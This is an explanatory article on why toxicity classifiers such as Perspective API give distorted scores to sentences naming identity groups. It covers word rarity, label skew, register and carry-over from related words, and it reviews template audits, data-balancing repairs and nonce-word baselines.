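# How Word Frequency and Register Distort Toxicity Scores for Identity Terms

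## What a toxicity score measures and why a group's name can change it

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely readers are to find it rude, hateful or otherwise toxic. Websites use the score to hide comments or queue them for moderators, and researchers use it to filter training data and grade what language models write. Identity terms, the words and phrases that name a demographic group, such as "Deaf", "Muslim" or "bisexual", distort these scores. Two harmless sentences that differ only in the group they name can get quite different scores, and the cause can't be identified from the scores alone. Sometimes readers take offence at the word, but often the difference has more to do with how frequent the word is, what sort of comments it appeared in, or what style of language it belongs to.

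### From labelled comments to a decision

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. A comment was toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive a reader out of the discussion. During training, the model adjusts its internal weights until its output comes close to the raters' labels. Newer classifiers are first pre-trained on a very large body of unlabelled text, from which they learn how words are used. For one such model, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports pre-training on about 4.6 billion comments and messages, mixed with general web text, followed by training on 38 million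 labelled records.

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Other programs send it text, and it returns scores for toxicity and related attributes such as insult and threat. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service.

The service's documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, so a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 in 10 would. Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, described its first toxicity model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. The two descriptions agree as long as a new text resembles toxic comments in the ways that put readers off. They can differ when the text names a group, because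 a polite sentence may resemble old insults merely by sharing that word with them.

To act on toxicity scores, a site picks a threshold and treats any comment that scores above it as toxic. For example, suppose a classifier gives four toxic comments scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five harmless ones 0.75, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags one of the five harmless comments, a false positive rate of 20%, and misses one of the four toxic ones, a false negative rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes the false positive, but the classifier then misses two toxic comments, and the false negative rate rises to 50%.

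AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. Two are in the wrong order because the harmless comment at 0.75 scores higher than the toxic comments at 0.70 and 0.40, so the AUC is 18/20, or 0.90. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

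A group can have a high AUC even when its harmless comments score too high. Suppose two harmless comments about a group get 0.60 and 0.65, and two toxic ones get 0.90 and 0.95. The AUC within the group is 1 because both toxic comments score above both harmless ones, yet a threshold of 0.5 flags all four. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare the group's harmless comments with toxic comments from the rest of the data. If there are four of those toxic comments and 6 of the 8 pairs are in the right order, this AUC is 0.75. A low value suggests that the group's scores are too high, which leads to false positives. They also compare the group's toxic comments with harmless comments from the rest of the data, and that AUC drops when the group's scores are too low.

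### Four reasons for a high score

If a model gives "I am a [term] person" a toxicity score of 0.75, one possible explanation is token sparsity, meaning the term is too rare in the training data for the model to have learned much about it. In the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues, "bisexual" appeared in 0.03% of all comments and 0.01% of the toxic ones, or about 38 comments, perhaps one of them toxic. If a model trained on those comments scored "I am a bisexual person" high, it could hardly have learned to do so from insults containing "bisexual". A low count suggests sparsity, but better evidence would be that other unfamiliar words in the same slot score about as high, including invented words that cannot offend anybody.

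Label skew is a separate problem, and it may affect common terms. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the same data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and early versions of the model gave even "I am a gay man" a high score. Someone with access to the training labels can detect the skew by checking whether the toxic share of comments containing the term is well above the toxic share of all comments. Outsiders mostly cannot do this for a commercial service. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation* that such services let an auditor send text and read the result but not inspect the model.

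A term can also score high because of its register, the style or variety of language it belongs to, such as clinical, formal, in-group or dialect. The best-known evidence concerns whole sentences. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Some of this bias comes from the labels in the training data. In a later study by Sap and colleagues, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. To test for the effect of register, an auditor keeps the group and the message the same and changes only the style, for instance by replacing an in-group term with a clinical one. If the score changes a lot, style accounts for at least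 part of the change, provided that the two terms are about equally familiar to the model and equally acceptable to readers.

A group's name can also raise the score because the word is offensive. "Cripple" in the slot would offend many readers, although some disabled people use the word for themselves. Training counts are little help in identifying such words, because a slur appears mostly in toxic comments and its label skew looks just like that of "gay". Only people can judge whether the word is offensive, preferably people it names, reading the sentence in context. They shouldn't be expected to agree, so the result depends partly on which readers are chosen. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments they rated, and even when they all found a comment toxic, they differed on whether it was,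 for example, a threat or an insult.

### Rare in which text?

People who call a term "rare" may have any of three bodies of text in mind, and the consequences differ.

A model represents a word poorly when the word is rare in its pre-training text. Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Rare Words*, tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google, by having it complete sentences. For "A lime is a ..." its most likely answers included "lemon" and "fruit". For "A kumquat is a ..." they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". They then ranked BERT's guesses for thousands of words and compared the ranks with how often each word occurs in a Wikipedia corpus of just under a billion words. In a test that asked for related words, such as other foods for "samosa", more than half of the words with over 256 occurrences had a correct answer among the first 16 guesses. For rarer words, the first correct answer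 most often came between the 64th and the 128th guess. However, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) found only weak correlations between word frequency and how well models captured such relations, with medians below 0.30 for every model, so a low count is a reason to suspect a poor representation but doesn't establish one.

Part of the difficulty is that most models split some words into fragments. A common kind of tokeniser, the component that does the splitting, builds its vocabulary from small pieces by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up whole, while rare words remain in fragments. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) shows that "her" stays whole while "xem", a form of the gender-neutral pronoun "xe", becomes "x" and "em".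 The model has to assemble "xem" from fragments that also occur in unrelated words and whose representations carry traces of those words. When Ovalle and colleagues gave such pronouns their own tokens before further training, the models used them correctly in up to 58.4% of cases, compared with 14.1% with the usual splitting. These results concern grammar, so applying them to toxicity scores is an inference, though a plausible one.

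Splitting words into subwords cannot fully explain these distorted scores, because they also occur in models that read raw bytes and have no fixed list of subwords. Lees and colleagues describe Perspective models of this kind, which Jigsaw introduced for ten languages in December 2021; it did not change its English model. In tests, harmless sentences containing the Korean or Japanese word for "homosexual" still received higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences from the rest of the data at least half the time.

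Rarity in the labelled data leaves the word's link to toxicity poorly determined. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, work out the statistics for a word that ought to reveal nothing about the label by itself, an assumption that suits "Muslim" better than it suits a slur. If n examples contain the word, the observed share with a given label scatters around the true share with a variance proportional to 1/n. With two equally common labels, chance stops being a good explanation once the observed share passes

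1/2 + z/(2√n),

where z depends on how sure one wants to be. Take z = 2. A word with 10,000 occurrences then needs a toxic share of only 51% to stand out, and a word with 100 needs 60%. A word with 4 occurrences would have to be toxic every time, and even that only just reaches the line. The same reasoning applies to "bisexual" in the Wikipedia comments, about a tenth of which were toxic. A word with no link to toxicity would appear in at most one toxic comment out of 38 roughly one time in nine, so the data fit a word that is safer than average and also a word that is perfectly ordinary.

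More data fixes this kind of rarity but not skew. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who, when the word appears with one of the two labels, discards the example with probability r and draws another. The other label's share then converges to 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, that is two thirds instead of one half, and a larger sample from the same collector only brings the estimate closer to two thirds. A word can also be common in English but rare in labeled data. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a review of hate speech datasets, found that class, disability and age get less attention than other identities.

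Rarity in the test set makes the auditor's estimate of the classifier's error noisy, but it has no effect on the classifier itself. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled random tweets from a single day, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Hate speech is so uncommon that the Kenyan sample contained 31 hateful tweets and the Indian one 430. If a classifier missed half of them, sampling error alone would leave its false negative rate uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way in Kenya and about 5 in India. An auditor studying one identity term would have only a fraction of those tweets to work with.

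### Too high or too low

A rare identity term can make a toxicity score too high or too low. The score can be too high when the model associates the term with toxicity through related words, either words built from the same fragments or words that occur in similar sentences. For example, "bisexual" occurs in contexts similar to those of "gay", so the model's bias on "gay" may also affect "bisexual". An unfamiliar word can also raise the score by making the whole sentence look unlike the harmless comments in the training data. The score can be too low when the text attacks a group that the model does not connect with attacks.

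There is a fair amount of evidence for deflation. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on hate towards one identity do poorly on hate towards others, especially across categories such as race and religion. In *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021), a study of models that identify hateful Twitter users, wrong labels explained 40% of the misses, and a quarter of the rest were users who attacked uncommon targets. Tonneau and colleagues compared the mix of targets in existing datasets with the mix in real tweets and found that detection was better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. These correlations are based on about a dozen languages and countries and provide little evidence about any single word, but they suggest that coverage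 of a group matters more than the volume of data.

Both errors can affect the same group. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services over-flagged content related to LGBTQIA+ people while missing implicit hate against them. A classifier that relies on the identity term will flag harmless sentences that contain it and miss attacks that leave it out. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) likewise found more false positives and more false negatives for groups that people stereotype as cold and incompetent.

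The sentence "I am a [term] person" can reveal only inflated scores, because it contains no attack for a model to miss. Detecting deflated scores requires hateful sentences about the same group, and these reveal failures that the rarity of a term does not explain. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that two of four current language models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, although "women" is one of the most common identity terms.

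## The 2018 Wikipedia comment classifier and terms seen mostly in insults

Jigsaw audited its raters' labels when it first evaluated the toxicity model behind Perspective API. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, users still found that harmless comments containing identity terms scored high. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the problem to how often the training comments used each term in an insult. Later researchers have repeatedly used their data and test sentences.

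### A test set made from templates

Dixon and colleagues had an ordinary test set of 31,866 comments, but only about ten of those would contain "bisexual" if the word were as common there as in the training data. They therefore also wrote sentence templates and filled them with identity terms, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. The templates include the harmless "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and the toxic "I hate all [term]". Some toxic templates don't attack the group. In one, the speaker belongs to the group and insults the reader. Every term goes through the same templates, so if the classifier makes more mistakes on one term than on another, the term must be the reason.

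The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a text to detect patterns in short runs of words. Training is partly random, so the team trained each version ten times. For each trained model, they chose the threshold at which the false positive rate equalled the false negative rate on the ordinary test set.

The original model had a mean AUC of 0.960 on the ordinary test set and 0.952 on the templates. Both figures are high, but the model treated some terms far worse than others, which became visible only when the team calculated error rates for each term.

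### From percentages to counts

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 common identity terms and, for 13 of them, published the share of toxic comments and the share of all comments that contain the term. To see what a model could learn from a term, one needs the reverse, the share of comments with the term that are toxic. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(toxic | term) = P(term | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(term).

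The paper reports the overall toxic share, P(toxic), only for the test set, where it is 9.6%. If the training set had the same share, about 12,271 of its 127,820 comments were toxic. Bayes' rule then gives 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576 for "gay", so about 368 of the 639 comments containing the word would be toxic.

The table below shows the same calculation for all 13 terms. The 95% intervals come from Wilson's formula, which needs only the two counts and still gives sensible results when one of them is very small. The last column gives each term's place in the paper's 50-term chart of false positive rates for the original model.

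| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Toxic / all (estimate) | Toxic share (95% interval) | Place in chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 368 / 639 | 58% (54–61%) | 5 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 37 / 77 | 48% (37–59%) | 1 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 98 / 256 | 38% (33–44%) | 6 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 12 / 51 | 24% (14–37%) | 4 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 5 / 26 | 19% (9–38%) | 3 |
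| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 25 / 128 | 19% (14–27%) | 29 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 110 / 895 | 12% (10–15%) | 34 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12 / 102 | 12% (7–19%) | not shown |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 86 / 767 | 11% (9–14%) | 14 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 6 / 64 | 10% (4–19%) | not shown |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 11 / 128 | 9% (5–15%) | not shown |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 2 / 38 | 6% (1–17%) | 22 |
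| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1 / 38 | 3% (0.5–13.5%) | 2 |

"Gay" is the only term that clearly appears in more toxic comments than harmless ones. Google makes a stronger claim, that most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. If Google was referring to the same data, the published percentages don't support this, since the toxic share is between 11% and 19% for comments containing "white", "black", "islam" or "muslim".

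The intervals cover only sampling error, and rounding matters more for the common terms. Every percentage in the paper's table is rounded to one significant figure. The "3%" for "gay" could be from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the "0.50%" from 0.45% to 0.55%, so the toxic share of comments containing "gay" could be between 44% and 75%. Even 44% is more than four times the average. Rounding matters less for the rarest terms, because comments come in whole numbers. A rounded share of 0.01% of 12,271 comments corresponds to between 0.6 and 1.8 comments, so exactly one toxic comment contained "bisexual".

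The assumed 9.6% scales every share by the same factor. If 12% of the training comments were toxic, every share would be a quarter higher, and the order of the terms would stay the same.

### Why "bisexual" scores high

"Bisexual" comes second in the chart of false positive rates, directly after "queer" and ahead of "gay", although by these counts it should be one of the safest words in the table. Comments containing it were toxic about a third as often as the average comment. The chart shows a point for each training run and no printed values, but its terms appear to run from the highest rate to the lowest. The paper's chart of false negative rates puts the terms in a different order, but "queer" and "bisexual" come first there too. This would be expected if both words raise toxicity scores, since they should then produce the most false positives and the fewest false negatives.

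Label skew in comments containing "bisexual" can't be the cause, because even the top of its interval, 13.5%, is well below the estimate for "muslim", which ranks 29th. Rarity alone doesn't explain it well either. "Heterosexual" occurs about as often as "bisexual", with perhaps one more toxic comment, and ranks 22nd. "Latinx" and "nonbinary" must have been even rarer on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they rank 18th and 23rd.

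A more promising explanation is carry-over from related words such as "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "lesbian". A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors near each other, as Google's *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias* (2018) describes. The instructions for Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the code released with the study, include downloading GloVe before training the Wikipedia models. GloVe is a ready-made set of word vectors, computed from which words occur together in a large body of text.

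Suppose, for example, that a filter has learned to respond with strength 1 to the vector for "gay". If the vectors have length 1 and the cosine similarity between "gay" and "bisexual" is 0.7 (an invented figure), the filter responds to "bisexual" with strength 0.7, however the comments containing "bisexual" were labeled. Training on the 37 harmless comments containing "bisexual" works against this response, but they make up 0.03% of the training data. The model may also be unable to move the two words' vectors apart. A later *Hands-on Tutorial* from the same project, which trains a similar network on other comments, keeps the GloVe vectors fixed during training.

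The tutorial's code keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words and drops the rest from the text before passing it to the model. If the 2018 models had the same limit, "bisexual", which appears in only 38 comments, might have been dropped. "I am a bisexual person" would then have reached the model as "I am a person", as would the same sentence with any other dropped word, so all dropped words would have identical error rates. The wide gap in the chart between "bisexual" and rarer words such as "latinx" suggests that "bisexual" was not dropped.

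Sentence length may have added to the problem. Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that their model was sensitive to length. A five-word template sentence is shorter than most real comments, so its score may start closer to the threshold, and a modest increase from a word like "bisexual" could be enough to raise it past the threshold.

None of this proves that the 2018 model's score for "bisexual" came from related words. Its developers at Conversation AI did warn that if every training comment about sexuality were an attack, a model would probably classify any discussion of sexuality as toxic. The most direct experiment used a different model. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on labelled news comments. They then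 deleted every training comment that contained any of 120 suspect words, which ranged from "muslim" and "liberal" to plain insults, and retrained the model.

The retrained model had no labelled examples of these words but was still biased against them. The AUC that Borkan and colleagues use to detect inflated scores fell from 0.88 to 0.86 on average, and from 0.90 to 0.86 for the cluster with words such as "muslim" and "feminist". Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the bias probably came from DistilBERT's pre-training. The deletion also made the classifier worse overall, lowering its F1 score (which combines precision with the share of toxic comments found) from 0.70 to 0.60, so some of the fall in AUC may be unrelated to the words.

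Borrowing from terms with similar meanings can't be the whole explanation. "Heterosexual" should have a vector close to that of "homosexual", and "LGBTQ" is closely related to "gay", but they are only 22nd and 25th in the chart. "Bisexual" may share more of the particular contexts that the model had learned to associate with insults, but the published results aren't enough to show whether it does. Someone could test this by deleting all comments with "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "lesbian", training the same network again, and checking whether the false positive rate for "bisexual" falls.

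### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the skew by adding passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. When they had 1,000 of the passages labelled as a check, 99.5% were non-toxic. They added 4,620 passages in all, enough for each of the terms with the most skewed data to bring the toxic share of examples containing it down to the average of the whole dataset.

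The published percentages allow a rough estimate of where these went. If N is the number of comments, a term reaches the average toxic share when N × P(term | toxic) comments contain it, so the number to add is

N × [P(term | toxic) − P(term)].

For "gay" this is 127,820 × 2.5%, or about 3,200 passages. The total for all the terms in the table that are over-represented in toxic comments is about 4,900, which is close to the actual number given rounding and that one passage can contain several terms. More than two thirds of the added text was probably there to balance "gay". For "bisexual" the formula gives a negative number, so the method would have added little or nothing for that term, although passages about gay people may well have mentioned bisexual people too.

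The team balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths. If most of the insults containing "gay" were short and most of the added passages were long, balancing only the overall toxic share could still let a model learn that "gay" in a short comment means toxicity. This error would have shown up on the test templates, which are short.

As a control, the team trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. These were roughly as long as the targeted passages, according to Conversation AI's notes. Any benefit from having more text, or more encyclopaedic text, should also appear in the control.

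To compare the models, Dixon and colleagues added up how far the false positive rate for each term, FPRₜ, lies from the rate for all terms together:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

The false negative version has the same form. If three terms have false positive rates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the overall rate is 0.4, the differences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 1.0. A sum of zero means only that every term has the same error rate, so a model that flagged 90% of the harmless sentences for every term would also get zero.

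| Sum of differences | Original model | Random control | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The repair reduced the false positive sum by 29% and barely affected general accuracy, with the AUC on ordinary comments falling from 0.960 to 0.959. It also reduced the differences in pinned AUC, a measure the same researchers later replaced with the AUC comparisons between groups.

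The sums make sense if they cover all ten training runs, since a single model can't score above 50 with 50 terms, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points in the original model and about 11 in the repaired one, which means most of the unevenness remained after the repair.

The control did slightly worse than the original model. The difference was larger in a demonstration by Conversation AI (2018), which trained each model three times. The sum of squared differences in pinned AUC was 0.036 for the original model, 0.016 for the repaired model and 0.076 for the control. Random articles rarely mention sexuality, so they add harmless text but few harmless examples of the terms that need them. This may have sharpened the contrast between those terms and everything else. Since the control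 did not improve on the original, the amount of added text alone can't explain the repaired model's improvement.

The added examples came from Wikipedia articles, which may explain why the repair didn't go further. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, trained BERT on Wikipedia comments and examined the 487 test comments that mention "gay". They found clusters of non-toxic comments in which words such as "LGBT" and "sexuality" also strongly influenced the model's decision. The model had evidently learned to treat neutral discussion of the subject as harmless. The researchers concluded that any added examples should differ from the contexts a model already handles correctly. Encyclopaedia articles are full of neutral discussion and contain few sentences like "I'm gay and I edit articles about trains",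 so they probably helped the 2018 model less than the same number of harmless personal comments would have. Dixon and colleagues knew that comments would be the more natural source, but harmless comments with these terms were scarce, which had caused the original problem.

### Deleting the terms instead

A model can learn to score "gay" as toxic from insults that contain the word. Removing the word or the comments from the training data mostly fails to prevent this in models with pre-training. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same Wikipedia data and removed comments that mentioned identity terms. This seemed to reduce bias only when they skipped pre-training and started from random weights. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, got the same result with BERT.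 In their experiments, even a model without pre-training became as biased as the others once a small number of comments with the term were put back in the data.

This is puzzling because the labelled data clearly matter. Steed and colleagues ran a regression to see what predicts a term's false positive rate after training. They measured pre-trained bias by having the model complete sentences about members of each group and scoring how negative the completions were. An increase of one standard deviation in negativity was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, while an increase of only 10% in the prevalence of toxic mentions in the labelled data was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. (Their printed formula for the false positive rate describes missed toxic comments, apparently by mistake, since the text and charts refer to false positives.) The bias against "gay", the worst case,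 did not shrink, and may have grown, when the model started from random weights rather than pre-trained ones.

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, suggest that other words act as proxies for the deleted term. During pre-training, a model learns to predict "gay" from the words around it and vice versa, so it comes to associate them closely. If a researcher then hides "gay" in the labelled comments but leaves the slurs and taunts that usually accompany it, the model learns that those words are toxic and, through the association, also rates "gay" as more toxic. A model that starts with random weights has no such associations, which would explain why deleting the term works in that case.

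Their method, D-BIAS, therefore hides the companions as well. It finds them with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x; y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The word "gay" occurs in 639 of the 127,820 comments. If another word occurs in 400, about 2 comments would contain both by chance. If 100 actually do, the ratio is 50 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is 3.9. Dividing the PMI by −log p(x, y), here 7.2, gives about 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1. D-BIAS hides the identity terms and every word whose value for any identity term reaches a set threshold, then trains the model as usual. Panda and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy on separate validation data.

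On 89,000 template sentences from the same project, plain BERT had an average false positive rate of 7.31% across groups, but it flagged practically every harmless sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". Hiding only the identity terms gave an average of 7.69%, and hiding 30% of all words at random gave 7.72%. D-BIAS reduced the average to 1.81% and the rate for "homosexual" from nearly 100% to about 30%.

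The paper gives two false positive rates for "gay", 18% in a chart caption and 38% in the text. Accuracy on the "gay" sentences rose to 83%. If half of those sentences are toxic, as in the 2018 set, the false positive and false negative rates must add up to about 34%, so 18% is more likely to be right. With either figure, the false positive rate fell by over 60%.

Template sentences make the problem look larger than it is in ordinary comments. On held-out Wikipedia comments, plain BERT's false positive rate for "homosexual" was 8.2%, and D-BIAS reduced it to 3.5%. When Ebert and colleagues inserted 13 of the 2018 identity terms into random harmless comments, the predicted probability of toxicity rose by only 0.06 on average. That average combines the worst terms with mild ones, but it also suggests that the rest of a longer comment can outweigh a single word. Short statements such as "I am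 gay" contain few other words for the model to use, and people write them when they introduce themselves.

On real comments, D-BIAS reduced the average false positive rate across groups from 3.55% to 1.69%, but it also reduced average accuracy on the same groups from 90.68% to 89.77%. Since the model produced fewer false positives but more errors overall, it must have missed more toxic comments in at least some groups.

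The method is also least reliable for rare terms. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that PMI favours words that occur together only a few times. Their top-ranked words for "Jewish" include "long-bearded", and those for "Muslim" include "divorce-divorce-divorce", which probably come from a handful of comments. A list for "bisexual", drawn from 38 comments, would consist largely of such chance pairings.

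## Invented words and rare first names as tests of unfamiliarity

"Bisexual" was rare in the 2018 Wikipedia comments, but it was also closely related to words such as "gay", so its high error rates don't isolate the effect of rarity. An invented word is a better test because it names no group, nobody has used it as an insult, and it has no related words whose associations it could pick up. If "I love blicket women" gets a much higher score than "I love Sikh women", the likely cause is the classifier's unfamiliarity with "blicket".

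### Eight nonce words in HolisticBias

In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) included eight nonce words (invented words with no meaning) in HolisticBias, a Meta AI dataset for comparing how language models treat different groups. The dataset has 594 descriptors in 13 categories, such as "Deaf", "Catholic" and "left-handed". The team brainstormed a first list, added related words from word vectors and a lexical database, and asked more than two dozen people, including members of some of the groups, to correct and extend it. They left out slurs but kept dated words such as "handicapped", and marked terms that their advisers discouraged. Combining the descriptors with nouns such as "woman", "guy" or "parent" in 26 sentence templates produces about 460,000 sentences.

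The invented words are "blicket", "stad", "mell", "coodle", "doff", "tannin", "fitch" and "tulver". They come from a 1991 experiment on how young children work out what a new word means.

Smith and colleagues used the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier, a 2021 model that detects unsafe remarks in conversations with chatbots, to find out which descriptors it treats as offensive. The classifier outputs the probability that a sentence is offensive, which is similar to a toxicity score but comes from different training labels. Smith and colleagues list descriptors only for selected score ranges, and just four of the invented words appear there.

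| Template | Mean score (standard deviation) | Nonce words | Real terms in the same range | Real terms in other ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm [a term person]" | 2.5% (8.6) | fitch: 3–4% | bi, transsexual | with a PhD: below 0.03%; gay, homosexual: 20–30% |
| "I love [term people]" | 45.2% (30.8) | fitch, tannin: 74–76% | with a limb difference, androgynous | Sikh, atheist: 24–26%; low-vision, with dementia: 99–100% |
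| "I hate [term people]" | 99.5% (1.1) | mell, stad, tannin: 85–97% | big, without speech | Muslim, Black, Deaf: 99.9–100% |

In the "I love" sentences, "fitch" and "tannin" score about 50 percentage points higher than "Sikh" and "atheist". Neither word names a real group, so a harmless sentence can get an inflated score without any prejudice against a group. In the "I hate" sentences, the invented words score lower than the names of well-known groups. "Muslim" and "Deaf" seem to add more to the hostility of "I hate" than an unknown word does.

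The invented words also provide a baseline for real terms. "With a limb difference" scores no higher than "fitch" in the same template, so unfamiliarity could explain the whole difference between its score and that of "Sikh". Unfamiliarity could hardly explain the score of "low-vision", which is 99–100%. In the "I'm" sentences, "gay" and "homosexual" score 20–30% and "fitch" only 3–4%, so something else must explain most of their score, perhaps label skew like that in the Wikipedia comments. The baseline has to come from the same template because scores vary widely between templates. The average "I like" sentence scores 46.9%, although it is as harmless as the average "I'm" sentence.

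The low "I hate" scores are harder to call an error. Most readers would find "I hate Muslim women" worse than "I hate mell women", and a good classifier should score the first as more toxic. The low scores become a problem when a real group's name is as unfamiliar to the classifier as "mell". This may be the case for "without speech", which describes disabled people but scores in the same range as the nonce words.

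With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would still flag all of these sentences, but the difference between their scores is large when expressed as odds. A score of 97% means odds of about 32 to 1 that the sentence is offensive, and 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, so naming a well-known group instead of using an unfamiliar name multiplies the odds by 30 or more. Suppose a veiled attack on a well-known group scores 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If an unfamiliar name divided those odds by 30, the score would drop to about 12% and the classifier would miss the attack. It is unknown whether the same factor applies to veiled attacks, but lowering the score does the least harm in sentences as explicit as "I hate".

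*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) reports a similar effect in Perspective API. Dogwhistles are coded expressions that insiders, but not outsiders, understand as references to a group. The researchers took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech classifiers, and filled them with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dogwhistle. Perspective gave dogwhistles the lowest scores across antisemitic, racist and transphobic terms. Most slurs scored about the same as the ordinary name or lower. Since a dogwhistle can be a common word, the low dogwhistle scores suggest that a score drops when the model doesn't connect a word with a group, whether or not the word is rare.

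### How much eight words can prove

Some of the nonce words are real words. Tannin is a substance in tea and wine, a fitch is a polecat, and to doff a hat is to take it off. The children in the 1991 experiment probably didn't know them, but they appear many times in the web text used to train a model, and "Fitch" is also part of well-known company names. This matters most for inflation, because both nonce words with high "I love" scores are real. "Mell" and "stad", which have low "I hate" scores, aren't ordinary English words.

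Perplexity measurements by Smith and colleagues partly answer this objection. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability, and in GPT-2 the nonce words had much higher perplexities than any other category. A model may have learned "tannin" and still assign "tannin women" a very low probability. The unfamiliarity would then lie in the combination, as it must for many classifiers with a phrase like "with a limb difference", whose words are all common.

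The "I love" scores are also not very unusual. A score of 75% is only about one standard deviation above the template's mean, and many ordinary descriptors, including "slender" and "beefy", score as high. If the nonce words were scored like other descriptors, one or two of the eight would probably score at least 75%. The scores of the other six would show whether nonce words are scored differently, but the published ranges don't include them.

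The evidence for deflation is better. Scores in the "I hate" template vary so little that 97% is already more than two standard deviations below the mean. Three of the 15 descriptors on the published list for the 85–97% range are nonce words. If the list is complete, a random draw of 15 from all 594 descriptors would include three or more nonce words less than once in a thousand tries. However, the list also includes the common words "big", "giant" and "radical". Like "mell", they don't name a frequently attacked group. The classifier may have learned which groups people commonly attack, in which case a rare group name scores low because it isn't among them, and a common one could score low for the same reason.

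Eight words are also too few to show that a real term scores higher than an unfamiliar word would. Suppose that an auditor scores N nonce words and k of them score at least as high as the term. If the term were just another unfamiliar word, the chance of its ranking this high would be

(k + 1)/(N + 1).

With eight nonce words, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or 11%, even if the identity term outscores all of them. The auditor would need 19 nonce words to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%. Nonce words also aren't interchangeable. When Smith and colleagues compared descriptors in RoBERTa using the template "[term people] are people", 16 of the 28 pairs of nonce words (57%) differed significantly in likelihood.

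Smith and colleagues counted how often one-word descriptors occur in 10 million training examples for BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot, and plotted the counts against the style of its replies, but not against the offensiveness scores. Few common descriptors drew confused replies, and the exceptions were mostly words with several meanings, such as "pan", "ace" and "poly". A plot against the offensiveness scores would have used hundreds of real words instead of eight odd ones, although BlenderBot's training data would be an imperfect guide to the classifier's training data.

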